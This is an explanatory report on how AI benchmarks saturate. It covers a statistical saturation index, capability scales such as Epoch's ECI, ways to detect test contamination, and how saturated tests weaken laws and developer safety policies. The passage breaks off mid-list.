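# Benchmark saturation and the move to open research problems and long-duration tasks

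## What a benchmark is and how fixed question sets reached their ceiling

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. For years, most of these tasks involved pictures or exam questions with known answers. The best models now score near the top on nearly all the famous benchmarks, so testers have begun to try other tasks, including unsolved mathematics problems and freelance projects that clients paid for.

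David Rein helped write GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and then joined METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), he described what usually happens to a benchmark. Models do badly at first, developers improve them, and eventually the best ones score 100%, or as close to it as errors in the benchmark allow. That highest practical score is the ceiling. A benchmark is saturated when the top models all score so close to the ceiling that their results no longer show which is better.

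### How a model gets its score

GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, has 198 multiple-choice questions. The testing company Vals AI publishes its whole procedure on its page for *GPQA Diamond*. In one question, two quantum states last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the model must choose which of four energy differences would let an experimenter tell them apart. A short-lived state has an uncertain energy, here by a little under a millionth of an electronvolt, and only one option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger than that uncertainty. Vals AI prompts the model to reason step by step and finish with a set sentence naming one letter. A short program finds that sentence and compares the letter with the answer key. Random guessing would score about 25%.

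On 1 September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the Vals AI table with 95.45%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20%. The test has 198 questions, so that lead was equal to half a question. The model in tenth place was four and a half questions behind the leader.

Rewording the prompt can change a model's score by more than gaps of that size. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, gives the effect as 4% to 5% on MMLU, an older and broader exam. It also records cases where independent testers got lower scores than the developer had announced. Comparisons are most reliable when one team runs both models in the same way.

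In the podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at the research group Epoch AI, sorts benchmarks by whether an ordinary program, another language model, or a person marks the answers. Nearly all traditional benchmarks use an ordinary program, which limits them to tasks with short or mechanically checkable answers.

People use benchmark scores to compare new models with existing ones and to track progress from year to year. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that many leading developers have also committed to basing their safeguards on measured capabilities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* presents a benchmark of freelance work as a guide for government policy as well as business.

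Six terms come up constantly in this field.

- A closed question is one whose correct answer the test's makers already know, like the question about quantum states.
- An open problem is one that nobody is known to have answered when the test comes out; several puzzles left by the mathematician Paul Erdős were open problems until AI systems solved them.
- Contamination means that test questions or their solutions appeared in a model's training data, as critics suspected of Meta's Llama 4 in 2025, though Meta disputed it.
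- An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools, for example one that writes a script to convert data files, runs it and repairs it when it fails.
- A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way of working, such as the program that passes an agent's commands to a terminal and returns the output.
- A human baseline is the measured score or working time of people on the same tasks; on one test of questions about images, people scored about 80% and the best model of 2022 scored 84.3%.

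### Five question sets and how long they lasted

ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released in 2009, contains more than 14 million labelled images. In the first of its yearly contests, in 2010, the winning program had the right label among its five guesses for about 72% of the images. By 2015, programs had passed a human tester on that measure. Later researchers counted only the first guess. On that stricter measure, the best score reached 91% in 2021 and rose by 0.1 of a percentage point the next year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023). Scores on most of the benchmarks the institute followed improved so little that its researchers left some out of their report.

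Language tests also reached their ceiling, and did so faster. Researchers introduced SuperGLUE, a group of reading and reasoning tasks, in 2019 because models had already reached the ceiling of its predecessor, GLUE. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites this succession as a standard case. The best model at SuperGLUE's launch scored 71.5, against a human baseline of 89.8. Models passed the human score in January 2021.

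By then Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had released MMLU, a much broader benchmark. It came out on 7 September 2020 with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law. OpenAI's GPT-3 had the first top score, 43.9%, while most other models scored close to chance. MMLU's makers estimated that experts in each subject would get about 89.8%. The leaderboard site Codesota lists GPT-4 at 86.4% in March 2023, Gemini Ultra at 90% that December and GPT-5.2 at 92.4% in February 2026. Reviewers who checked 5,700 of the questions by hand in 2024 estimated that 6.5% of the set contained errors, so a score in the low nineties may be about as high as a model can legitimately get, which would explain why the later gains were slow.

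Developers have largely stopped reporting MMLU scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found none reported for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. The study also warns against drawing strong conclusions from a missing score, since a developer may drop a test because of its cost or for marketing reasons.

MMLU-Pro, introduced in June 2024, was a direct attempt to fix MMLU. It has more than 12,000 questions with ten answer choices each, so random guessing scores 10% instead of 25%. GPT-4o led at launch with about 73%. The new benchmark separated models better for a while. Stanford HAI reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were 1% apart on MMLU but 9% apart on MMLU-Pro. By early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 91.2%, and the top fifteen models were within just over four points of one another.

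GPQA took more work to build. Its makers hired experts to write graduate-level questions, then had experts in other fields try them to confirm that, for example, a chemistry question was hard for a physicist. Non-experts who spent half an hour on each question with free use of the web scored 34%. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA was released in November 2023. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, dates real saturation to the winter of 2025, two years later. In the Vals AI table, the first GPT-4o scored 50%, o1 (OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length) scored 73%, and GPT-5 scored 86%. Many models then scored in the nineties, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

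ImageNet lasted about a decade, but the lifespans of the other four benchmarks do not show a steady decline. SuperGLUE, the oldest of the four, lasted about twenty months, roughly as long as MMLU-Pro, while GPQA lasted two years and MMLU a little over three. Burnham's account fits these dates better than the common claim, made in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) and by Stanford HAI, that benchmark lifespans have shrunk from years to months. In his account, a few sudden jumps in ability each saturated several benchmarks at once. These jumps came around GPT-4, then with reasoning models, then with coding agents. Some mathematics benchmarks were saturated as soon as o1 appeared, but GPQA lasted about another year.

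### Who proposed moving on, and to what

In January 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, and the data company Scale AI released a large, very hard closed-ended exam. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) argued that scores above 90% on MMLU had made progress difficult to measure, and they intended their own set as the "final closed-ended academic benchmark" of its kind. Nine months later several of the same people published a test that gave AI agents real freelance projects. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Teichmann and colleagues (2025) wrote that it "remains unclear" how gains on tests of knowledge and reasoning turn into economic value. Their main figure is the automation rate, which the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines as the share of projects on which human judges find the AI's work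 at least as good as the professional's. The Center also kept working on closed-ended questions, and in September 2026 it and Scale AI issued a refined set of 1,000 questions from the exam.

Kwa and colleagues at METR listed three other faults in existing benchmarks. First, the tasks are often artificial and have little economic value. Second, test makers often choose questions that current models fail, which biases any comparison with people; Humanity's Last Exam is one of their two examples. Third, each benchmark saturates so soon that no single scale can cover both GPT-2, from 2019, and Claude 3.7, from 2025. Rein said on AXRP that, without such a scale, people looked at the easy problems of 2017 and the hard ones of 2025 and judged by eye how far models had come. METR proposed measuring tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and reporting the task length at which a model succeeds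 half the time.

Sets of long tasks can also become too easy for models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its enlarged task set as "nearly saturated". The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that when METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, only five of its 228 tasks were long enough to challenge the model at its estimated level of 16 hours or more.

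Epoch AI made the most general proposal in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). It describes classic benchmarks as text-only tasks, easy to grade, that human experts can do within several hours, and it recommends giving up at least one of those properties. One option is to add images. Epoch's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA kit, gave models the instruction manual and asked in which step each part first appears. The top models scored around 40%. Other options are much longer tasks, work that only a person can judge, or problems beyond any human expert. Epoch had already tried the last option in *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a set of research questions that professional mathematicians had attempted without success, chosen so that a program can check a solution. When it announced the set, Epoch expected AI systems to solve such problems soon, and wanted to know in advance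 how hard people had tried to solve them and whether the answers mattered.

Epoch's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* starts with whether AI can do a whole messy job, since most benchmarks so far cover narrow tasks such as fixing a bug or writing a report. This is close to the Center for AI Safety's concern with paid work.

### The case for keeping fixed question sets

Fixed question sets are cheap to run, though one as carefully made as GPQA is expensive to write. At the prices and answer lengths in the Vals AI table, putting all 198 GPQA Diamond questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro once costs less than $20, and no one has to mark the answers. Anyone can repeat the test next month on another model and compare the results directly. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues needed 2,529 hours of skilled people's time to establish how long their tasks take.

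A question set that no longer separates the best models can still separate weaker ones. GPT-5 and its two smaller versions scored 86%, 80% and 63% on GPQA Diamond, which helps someone decide whether a cheaper version is good enough. Models from Indian developers get their strongest results on MMLU and on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, while the leading laboratories no longer report scores on either.

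Old question sets may also hold information that the score alone doesn't capture. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) starts from that finding. Because new tasks take so long to write and check, it studies transcripts of models solving easy questions and tries to predict from them how the models will do on harder ones.

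It is still unclear what a high score means. Adamczewski says that if he had been told in 2020 that AI would handle questions like GPQA's, he would have predicted far larger economic effects than had appeared when models were getting half of them right. Burnham replies that a good GPQA score shows that a model can answer self-contained science questions of that sort, and that people were wrong to expect more from it. His logic seems right, but a buyer or regulator usually wants to know what a model can do beyond the test, and they can only guess at that from a fixed question set.

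### The questions a test builder has to answer

Someone who must build or choose a test of the best current models has to work through the following:

1. Is the present benchmark saturated, or have the top models merely tied at a score well below the ceiling?
2. Why did the scores bunch together? The models may have improved, the questions may have leaked into training data, or the answer key may be wrong.
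3. Can harder questions with known answers still separate the models, and for how long?
4. Which tasks do people find easy and models still fail?
5. Which unsolved problems have solutions that a computer can check?
6. If only experts can judge an answer, how should they grade it?
7. How long do the tasks take a skilled person, and at what length do models start to fail?
8. What can puzzles and games that last for hours add?
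9. What share of paid work can AI do to the standard a client would accept?
10. Which of these methods has enough evidence behind it to support a decision, and what is still unknown?

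## Deciding whether a benchmark is saturated

Scores alone don't show whether a benchmark is saturated. A two-point gap between models may be due to chance on a test with 200 questions but reflect a real difference on one with 10,000. Scores can also cluster at 40% for a while, then spread out again when a new kind of model arrives.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Mubashara Akhtar, Anka Reuel and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are both near the ceiling and too close to separate statistically. If the scores are close together but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. The paper's conference slides give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, as an example of stagnation that ended after a breakthrough in how models work.

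The definition deliberately leaves out human performance because good human baselines are often missing, and because two models can both beat people and still differ clearly from each other.

### Calculating the saturation index

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues turn the idea of a statistical tie into a number between 0 and 1. Anyone with a leaderboard and a calculator can work it out:

1. Write down the scores of the five best models as fractions. Only the top score, s₁, and the fifth, s₅, enter the formula.
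2. Take the square root of the number of questions, n. This is the "effective size" of the test.
3. Estimate how large a gap chance could produce. This is the standard error of the difference: SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n ].
4. Divide the gap between first and fifth by that error: R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.
5. The saturation index is exp(−R²).

An index near 1 means the top five are practically tied. The paper calls saturation very high at 0.9 or above, high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, low from 0.01 to 0.3, and very low below 0.01.

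Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 92% on a test of 1,000 questions. The square root of 1,000 is about 31.6, which gives a standard error of 6.2 percentage points. Dividing the 3-point gap by the standard error gives an R of 0.48, so the index is 0.79, or high saturation.

If the formula uses the full 1,000 instead of its square root, with the same scores, the standard error shrinks to 1.1 points, R rises to 2.7, and the index falls to about 0.0006, which is very low. By the usual statistical convention, a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors is unlikely to be luck, so with the full sample size the difference between these two models counts as real.

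The paper uses the square root of the number of questions because benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the full number, the largest benchmarks would almost always look unsaturated. The square root is reasonable for ranking 60 very different benchmarks, but it exaggerates the noise in any one of them. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, and its top five models were 11.4 points apart in the paper's data. That gap is only 1.2 standard errors with the square root, but more than eight with the full number. Someone who wants to know whether two particular models differ should use the full number or, better, compare the models' answers question by question, since both were given the same questions.

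### Ties at the top and ties at the bottom

In a hypothetical test of 68 very hard problems, the best model scores 3% and the fifth-best scores 0%. The standard error is 5.9 points, R is 0.5, and the index is 0.77. This index is almost the same as for the models at 95% and 92%, even though almost every problem in this test is unsolved.

The index covers only one of the two conditions for saturation, that the scores are close. The formula uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so any models tied for the top score count as being at the ceiling. For example, the top five models on LiveBench, whose makers replace its questions regularly, were within 1.09 points of one another at around 79%. Its index was 0.99, higher than the 0.92 for MATH-500, where the top five scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The paper itself describes LiveBench as stagnated.

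So a high index has to be read alongside the scores themselves and a separate estimate of the highest achievable score. For MMLU, that estimate can be based on the 6.5% error rate that reviewers found in its questions.

GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, passes both checks. In the paper's data from late 2025, Grok 4 is first with 87.7% and GLM 4.6 is fifth with 82.9%, which gives an index of 0.88. The paper lists the test as having 564 questions, which would give an index of 0.80, still high. On the Vals AI scores from September 2026, the index for the top five must have been at least 0.93.

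### What happened to 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and generally kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had a usable leaderboard. They added others to fill gaps, for instance in languages other than English. The 60 benchmarks ranged in age from one month to nine and a half years.

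Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The index is high whenever models tie, so the 29 include benchmarks like LiveBench, where scores stagnated below the ceiling. The share of benchmarks that had reached their ceiling was therefore smaller than the "nearly half" in the paper's abstract.

The researchers also tested six common beliefs about what makes a benchmark last.

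| Property | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Private test questions | 4 private, 56 public | No meaningful difference |
| Open-ended answers | 31 open-ended, 28 closed-ended | No meaningful difference |
| Several languages | 16 multilingual, 44 English-only | Multilingual sets were less saturated, but also 16 months younger on average |
| Who made the questions | Experts, crowdworkers, or programs and models | Expert-made sets were less saturated at similar ages; synthetic sets were too, but most are recent |
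| Fixed templates | 14 with templates, 46 without | No significant difference |
| Popularity | Citations and appearances in developers' reports | No significant link after adjusting for age |

The result for private questions is the most surprising, because hiding the questions is the standard defence against contamination. It is also the least certain, since four private benchmarks are far too few to rule out a useful effect. Still, the study suggests that hiding the questions isn't enough for a benchmark to keep distinguishing the best models, which makes sense if models are simply getting better at the task.

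Expert authorship is the only one of the six with some support, but the groups differed in age, and the paper says only that expert-made questions may help.

#### Age and test size

The paper identifies age and test size as the most consistent predictors of saturation, but the evidence on age is thin. Of the benchmarks released within the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. The high saturation rate among the newer benchmarks is more striking than the difference between the two groups.

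Age was a stronger predictor in a statistical model that used all the properties together and accounted for 88% of the variation in the index. But a model with that many properties can fit 60 data points well without predicting new ones accurately. The 40 benchmarks with documented faults, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, were also older, averaging 51.5 months compared with 30.9 months for the rest. A correlational study can't establish whether scores on older benchmarks converged because of the faults, years of practice on the same questions or lower starting difficulty.

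The link between the index and test size comes partly from how the index is calculated. More questions mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index, even if the models' scores stay the same. If the test with scores of 95% and 92% had 10,000 questions instead of 1,000, its index would drop from 0.79 to 0.48. Using more questions is still good advice, since small tests can't resolve small gaps between models, but the link doesn't explain why benchmarks saturate.

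#### How firm the categories are

When the researchers compared the first model with the third instead of the fifth, only 29 of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same category. When they used the full number of questions instead of its square root, 11 did. The benchmarks' ranking changed much less, with rank correlations of 0.88 or more, and the paper reports that most benchmarks that changed category moved to a neighbouring one. The index is therefore decent evidence that MATH-500 is more saturated than Humanity's Last Exam was, but poor evidence for any exact count of saturated benchmarks.

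Leaderboards are another source of error. Many are out of date, and two leaderboards for the same benchmark may use different prompts or graders. Omitting a single model can change the gap between first and fifth place as much as a real advance can.

### Putting every benchmark on one scale

Another approach is to judge benchmarks together rather than one at a time. If two pupils sit different exams, their marks aren't comparable, but if enough other pupils sat both exams, a statistician can work out which exam was harder and adjust the marks. This method is called item response theory, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces it to educational testing, where it serves the same purpose.

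Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to AI. Their equation is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. With a slope α of 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should get 73%, and a model two units above it 88%. A larger α makes the curve steeper. Models then go from failing the benchmark to acing it over a short stretch of capability, so a steep benchmark separates similar models well for a while and then saturates quickly.

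The team had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all those scores together, so two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared on one scale. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. The team fixed them using WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language puzzles. On the resulting scale, the first GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

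Epoch AI publishes a continually updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

The fitted curve is the useful part for judging a single benchmark. Epoch AI points out that the curve is almost flat near 0% and near 100%, so models of very different capability get about the same score there. If the best models are on the upper flat part, the benchmark is too easy for them. If they are on the lower flat part, it is still too hard. The saturation index doesn't distinguish the test with scores of 95% and 92% from the one with 3% and 0%, but the curve does. Epoch also uses a rule of thumb for its separate subject indexes, requiring a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks because results outside that range are too noisy.

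The curve is less reliable for the newest and hardest tests. Few models have scored well on them, so most of the data come from the bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these tests are.

#### Current scores and how much they hide

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored a record 174 on the ECI. The previous best was 169, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch had just switched to a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model and the probability that one model is ahead of another. For example, GPT-6 Astra had a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Alexander Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*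 that Epoch made the change to justify its uncertainty estimates better and to compare models directly in this way.

A 72% probability is more helpful than a ranking alone. Weeks earlier, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the same two models were tied for first place.

A single overall score can hide differences between domains. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra first took the lead on the general index, it scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A buyer who used the general index to choose a programming model would have picked the one that scored lower on software engineering.

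The index also gives little indication of whether a model's work is good enough to use. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

The ordering of models itself seems fairly solid. *Messier* (2026), a study of agents' results on many benchmarks, fitted a simpler equation without slopes to its own data, and its ordering agreed with Epoch's across the 74 models the two had in common.

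### The objection that capability has no unit

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. It reports that the best score on this scale has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that capability has no unit that stays the same size across the scale, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. If one pupil gets six questions out of ten and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would say 50% better. In his view, benchmarks can rank models but can't measure how far apart they are.

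The ECI's distances depend on the S-shaped curve chosen for its equation. On that curve, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit, and so does going from 73% to 88%. Other curves would give other distances, and the data don't show which curve is right. Lewis cites Epoch's own comparison, in which a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores just as well. He grants that the choice of curve matters little overall, because replacing the scores with simple ranks hardly changes the graph.

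His more serious worry is that test makers choose benchmarks to suit the models of the day. Around 2024 they produced many mathematics, coding and reasoning tests, just as developers began to train models to reason. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. If the tests shifted towards what the new models were good at, some of the jump from 6 to 14 points a year may come from the choice of tests. The equation can separate a change in the models from a change in the tests only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape, which he doubts.

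The same data also fit a real acceleration, and he calls his case "far from conclusive". He didn't recalculate the index from only the older or only the newer benchmarks, which would have been an obvious check.

Lewis makes a similar point about METR's measure of task length, the time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had 719. If minutes were the unit of capability, that single update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which he finds absurd. But minutes do have a meaning outside the test. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the ECI can include many more benchmarks because it isn't tied to any outside quantity, but it is harder to interpret for the same reason.

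The objection is strong against claims about speed, such as "progress has doubled" or "progress is slowing", but much weaker against a claim that a benchmark is saturated. Deciding whether a test still separates the best models requires only a reliable ranking of them, which Lewis accepts that benchmarks can usually provide. For larger questions, such as whether AI is a serious cybersecurity risk, he suggests tracking concrete signs like incident counts and insurance premiums alongside the test results.

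### Retiring, revising or keeping the test

If the best models are tied near the ceiling and the test is sound, those models can probably now do the task it covers. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* treats that as real progress. Evaluators can then drop the test from comparisons between frontier models and use it only for weaker ones.

If models tie below the maximum score, the benchmark should be checked for faults before anyone writes new questions. The answer key may be wrong, or the grading program may reject correct solutions (see the next section). Such faults are common enough to check for every time. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch had reviewed eight benchmarks. Epoch verified one, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

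Even a test with good questions may be too short to distinguish models with similar scores. A gap between 95% and 92% needs about 520 questions to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and a gap between 95% and 94% needs about 4,000. GPQA Diamond has 198, too few to separate models that close. Running each model several times removes some of the randomness in its answers, but it can't make up for a small sample of questions.

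Akhtar and colleagues also recommend replacing questions regularly, but their own data give this only weak support. They name Dynabench, BIG-Bench and Holistic Evaluation of Language Models as examples of resistant designs, though none is among their 60 benchmarks. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which are among the 60, do get new questions, and their indexes were 0.99 and 0.77. New questions protect against memorised answers but don't make a test harder for a model that has learned the skill.

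When all the models score near zero, it usually makes sense to keep the test and wait, perhaps adding some easier questions so that early progress is visible. A test whose scores are still spread out doesn't need to change, but its results should be reported honestly. The paper recommends that leaderboards show confidence intervals and the spread among the top models. It also recommends giving results by subskill, since two models with equal totals may fail on different things.

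It also asks test makers to decide before release when they will revise or retire a benchmark. Deciding early prevents anyone from keeping a flattering test in use, or dropping an awkward one, after seeing who is winning.

### Saturated tests in laws and safety policies

According to the conference slides, fixed lists of benchmarks in governance "may be especially vulnerable" because officials often can't update them as fast as the tests become outdated. A developer can drop an old benchmark in an afternoon, but a legislature can't change a law that quickly. The worst case is a saturated test with known faults, because it makes an open question about capability look settled.

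The slides mention Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which sets out when a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk. Saturation is less of a problem for the article than it would be for a list of named tests, because the article refers to benchmarks in general terms and lets the European Commission add to them as the technology changes. If a regulator in 2023 had set the threshold for "expert-level science" at 80% on GPQA Diamond, GPT-5 would have crossed it in 2025, and by late 2026 the rule would no longer have distinguished between the leading models.

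Developers' own safety policies have the same weakness. In many of them, the developer promises stronger safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, and uses tests to show that it hasn't. A low score is some reassurance, as long as the testers tried hard to get the best out of the model. A score near the top can't show that the model is below that level, but it doesn't prove that the model has reached it either, because the test tasks are usually simpler than causing real harm. The developer then has to apply the stronger safeguards anyway, build a harder test, or rely on expert judgement. All three are slower or more expensive than running the old test, so it is best to plan the replacement before scores get close to the maximum. Outside evaluators face the same problem, as METR did with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

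Anthropic has tried to get around this by pooling its tests. Its safety evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview included a version of the ECI that tracks capability over time, according to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A companion page, *Epoch AI*, reports that the data cover about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to the company, and that the scores aren't comparable with Epoch's public ones. Pooling helps because when a model maxes out one test, the others can still provide information about it. But watching such an index for a sudden speed-up means relying on the distances between scores, which Lewis distrusts. The pool also needs enough hard tests, because hundreds of saturated benchmarks can't place a new model any better than one can.

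A safety test that every model fails also needs monitoring. Its scores may stay near zero for a year and then jump with one release, as they did on several ordinary benchmarks when reasoning models arrived. The failures may also come from a broken grader, so a skilled person should solve some of the tasks and confirm that the grader accepts the solutions before anyone treats near-zero scores as evidence of safety.

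## Working out why the scores bunched together

Scores can bunch together for at least five reasons, only some of which mean that the models got better. Each reason has its own check, and one benchmark may need several checks.

| Cause | Check | Is it real progress? |
|---|---|---|
| The models learned the skill | Write new questions of the same kind and difficulty | Yes |
| Test questions leaked into training data | Compare original questions with reworded ones, or older questions with newer ones | Only the part of the score that survives the check |
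| Developers trained on that type of question | Keep the skill the same but change the format or requirements | Yes for that type of question, uncertain beyond it |
| The answer key or grader is wrong | Have experts review the questions that the best models fail | Unknown until someone corrects the scores |
| The makers kept only questions that models failed | Test the same models on a sample that nobody filtered | Usually some, but the jump in scores exaggerates it |

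### Trying new questions

If models have learned what a benchmark tests, they should do about as well on new questions of the same kind. This is difficult to check because the new questions must be exactly as hard as the old ones.

Datacurve, a data company, wrote DeepSWE's 113 programming tasks from scratch and did not add the solutions to the public projects the tasks are based on. Epoch AI notes that this limits contamination. In May 2026 VentureBeat reported that frontier models' scores spanned 70 points on DeepSWE and 30 on the older SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. VentureBeat suggested that some mid-tier models had been doing too well on easier, possibly contaminated tests. But if DeepSWE is harder, a weak model could get those two scores without having seen the older tasks.

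One way to separate the two explanations is to test both sets on a model that finished training before either set came out. If that model also does much worse on the new set, the new set is harder. If it does equally well on both but a newer model does worse on the new set, the newer model was probably exposed to the old questions in training.

### Looking for leaked questions

Some models show contamination by reciting the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) examined four Chinese base models, which have completed only the first stage of training, in which they learn from a huge collection of text. The researchers showed each model a few solved questions and a new one, let it keep writing past its answer, and compared the extra text with the rest of the test. They counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer.

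Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a misspelling of "example". It also recited 80.1% of the school mathematics questions in GSM8K. DeepSeek's base model recited 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K. When the researchers marked every recited question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models.

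That adjustment is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question it can also recite. The published figures imply that ERNIE got about 92% of its recited GSM8K questions right and about 86% of the others. The leak is certain, but it may have added only about five points to the GSM8K score. It could have added more if exact matching missed many questions the model had seen.

#### Rewording the questions

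A model that has memorised a question should do worse when the wording changes. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, checked this way of detecting memorisation on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Training on the test questions gave models an advantage of about 19 points on the original wording, while training on the legitimate practice questions gave none.

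They also found that rewording can give a wrong result in two ways. Rewording HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, made it harder and lowered even clean models' scores by about 21 points. Any other model's drop therefore has to be compared with a clean model's. Rewording also failed to detect models that had trained on the reworded questions, though entirely new questions did detect them.

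Contamination barely affected the ranking of 47 public models from the Llama 3 generation and earlier. No model moved more than three places when the questions changed. That makes sense if all the models had been trained on about the same amount of the test, but that clearly wasn't true of ERNIE and DeepSeek, so the finding may not hold for newer models.

#### Comparing dates

Another method is to compare questions from before and after a model's training cut-off, the date its training data ends. The results conflict. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models were between 5 and 26 percentage points more accurate on questions whose outcomes were known before their cut-off. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, found no such advantage, as 14 of 15 models did at least as well on the newer material.

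The type of question probably explains much of the difference. A forecasting question becomes a question about past events once the outcome is known, whereas professional knowledge changes slowly. Sample size also matters, since *ORQA* had only three questions from after GPT-5.4's cut-off.

#### Leaks in agent tasks

An agent can also reveal prior knowledge of a task's tests by following rules that aren't in its instructions. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and hidden tests check the range of each of the four voices. When asked to list its instructions, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro included all four ranges, although the instructions contained none of them. Textbooks also give vocal ranges, so this example is weak evidence, but the overall count is stronger. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, an automatic judge found hidden rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro's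 work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

Removing exact copies of test questions from training data isn't enough to prevent inflated scores, because reworded copies can raise scores even on questions the model hasn't seen. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training items were reworded duplicates of test questions. After training at that rate on duplicates of questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the benchmark's other questions.

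### Training on the type of question

A developer can raise a score without ever having the test questions. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. The GPQA question about two quantum states shows how this could work:

1. The developer reads the benchmark's description and a few sample questions, which show that it asks for one of four options on graduate-level science.
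2. Staff or another model write thousands of similar questions with known answers. For the quantum question, a short script could vary the two lifetimes and calculate which energy difference is large enough.
3. The model tries each question several times, and its reasoning varies from one attempt to the next.
4. A program gives an attempt 1 point if the final letter matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. This is what "verifiable" means in the field's phrase "verifiable rewards": as Raschka (2025) explains in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, a fixed procedure can mark the answer.
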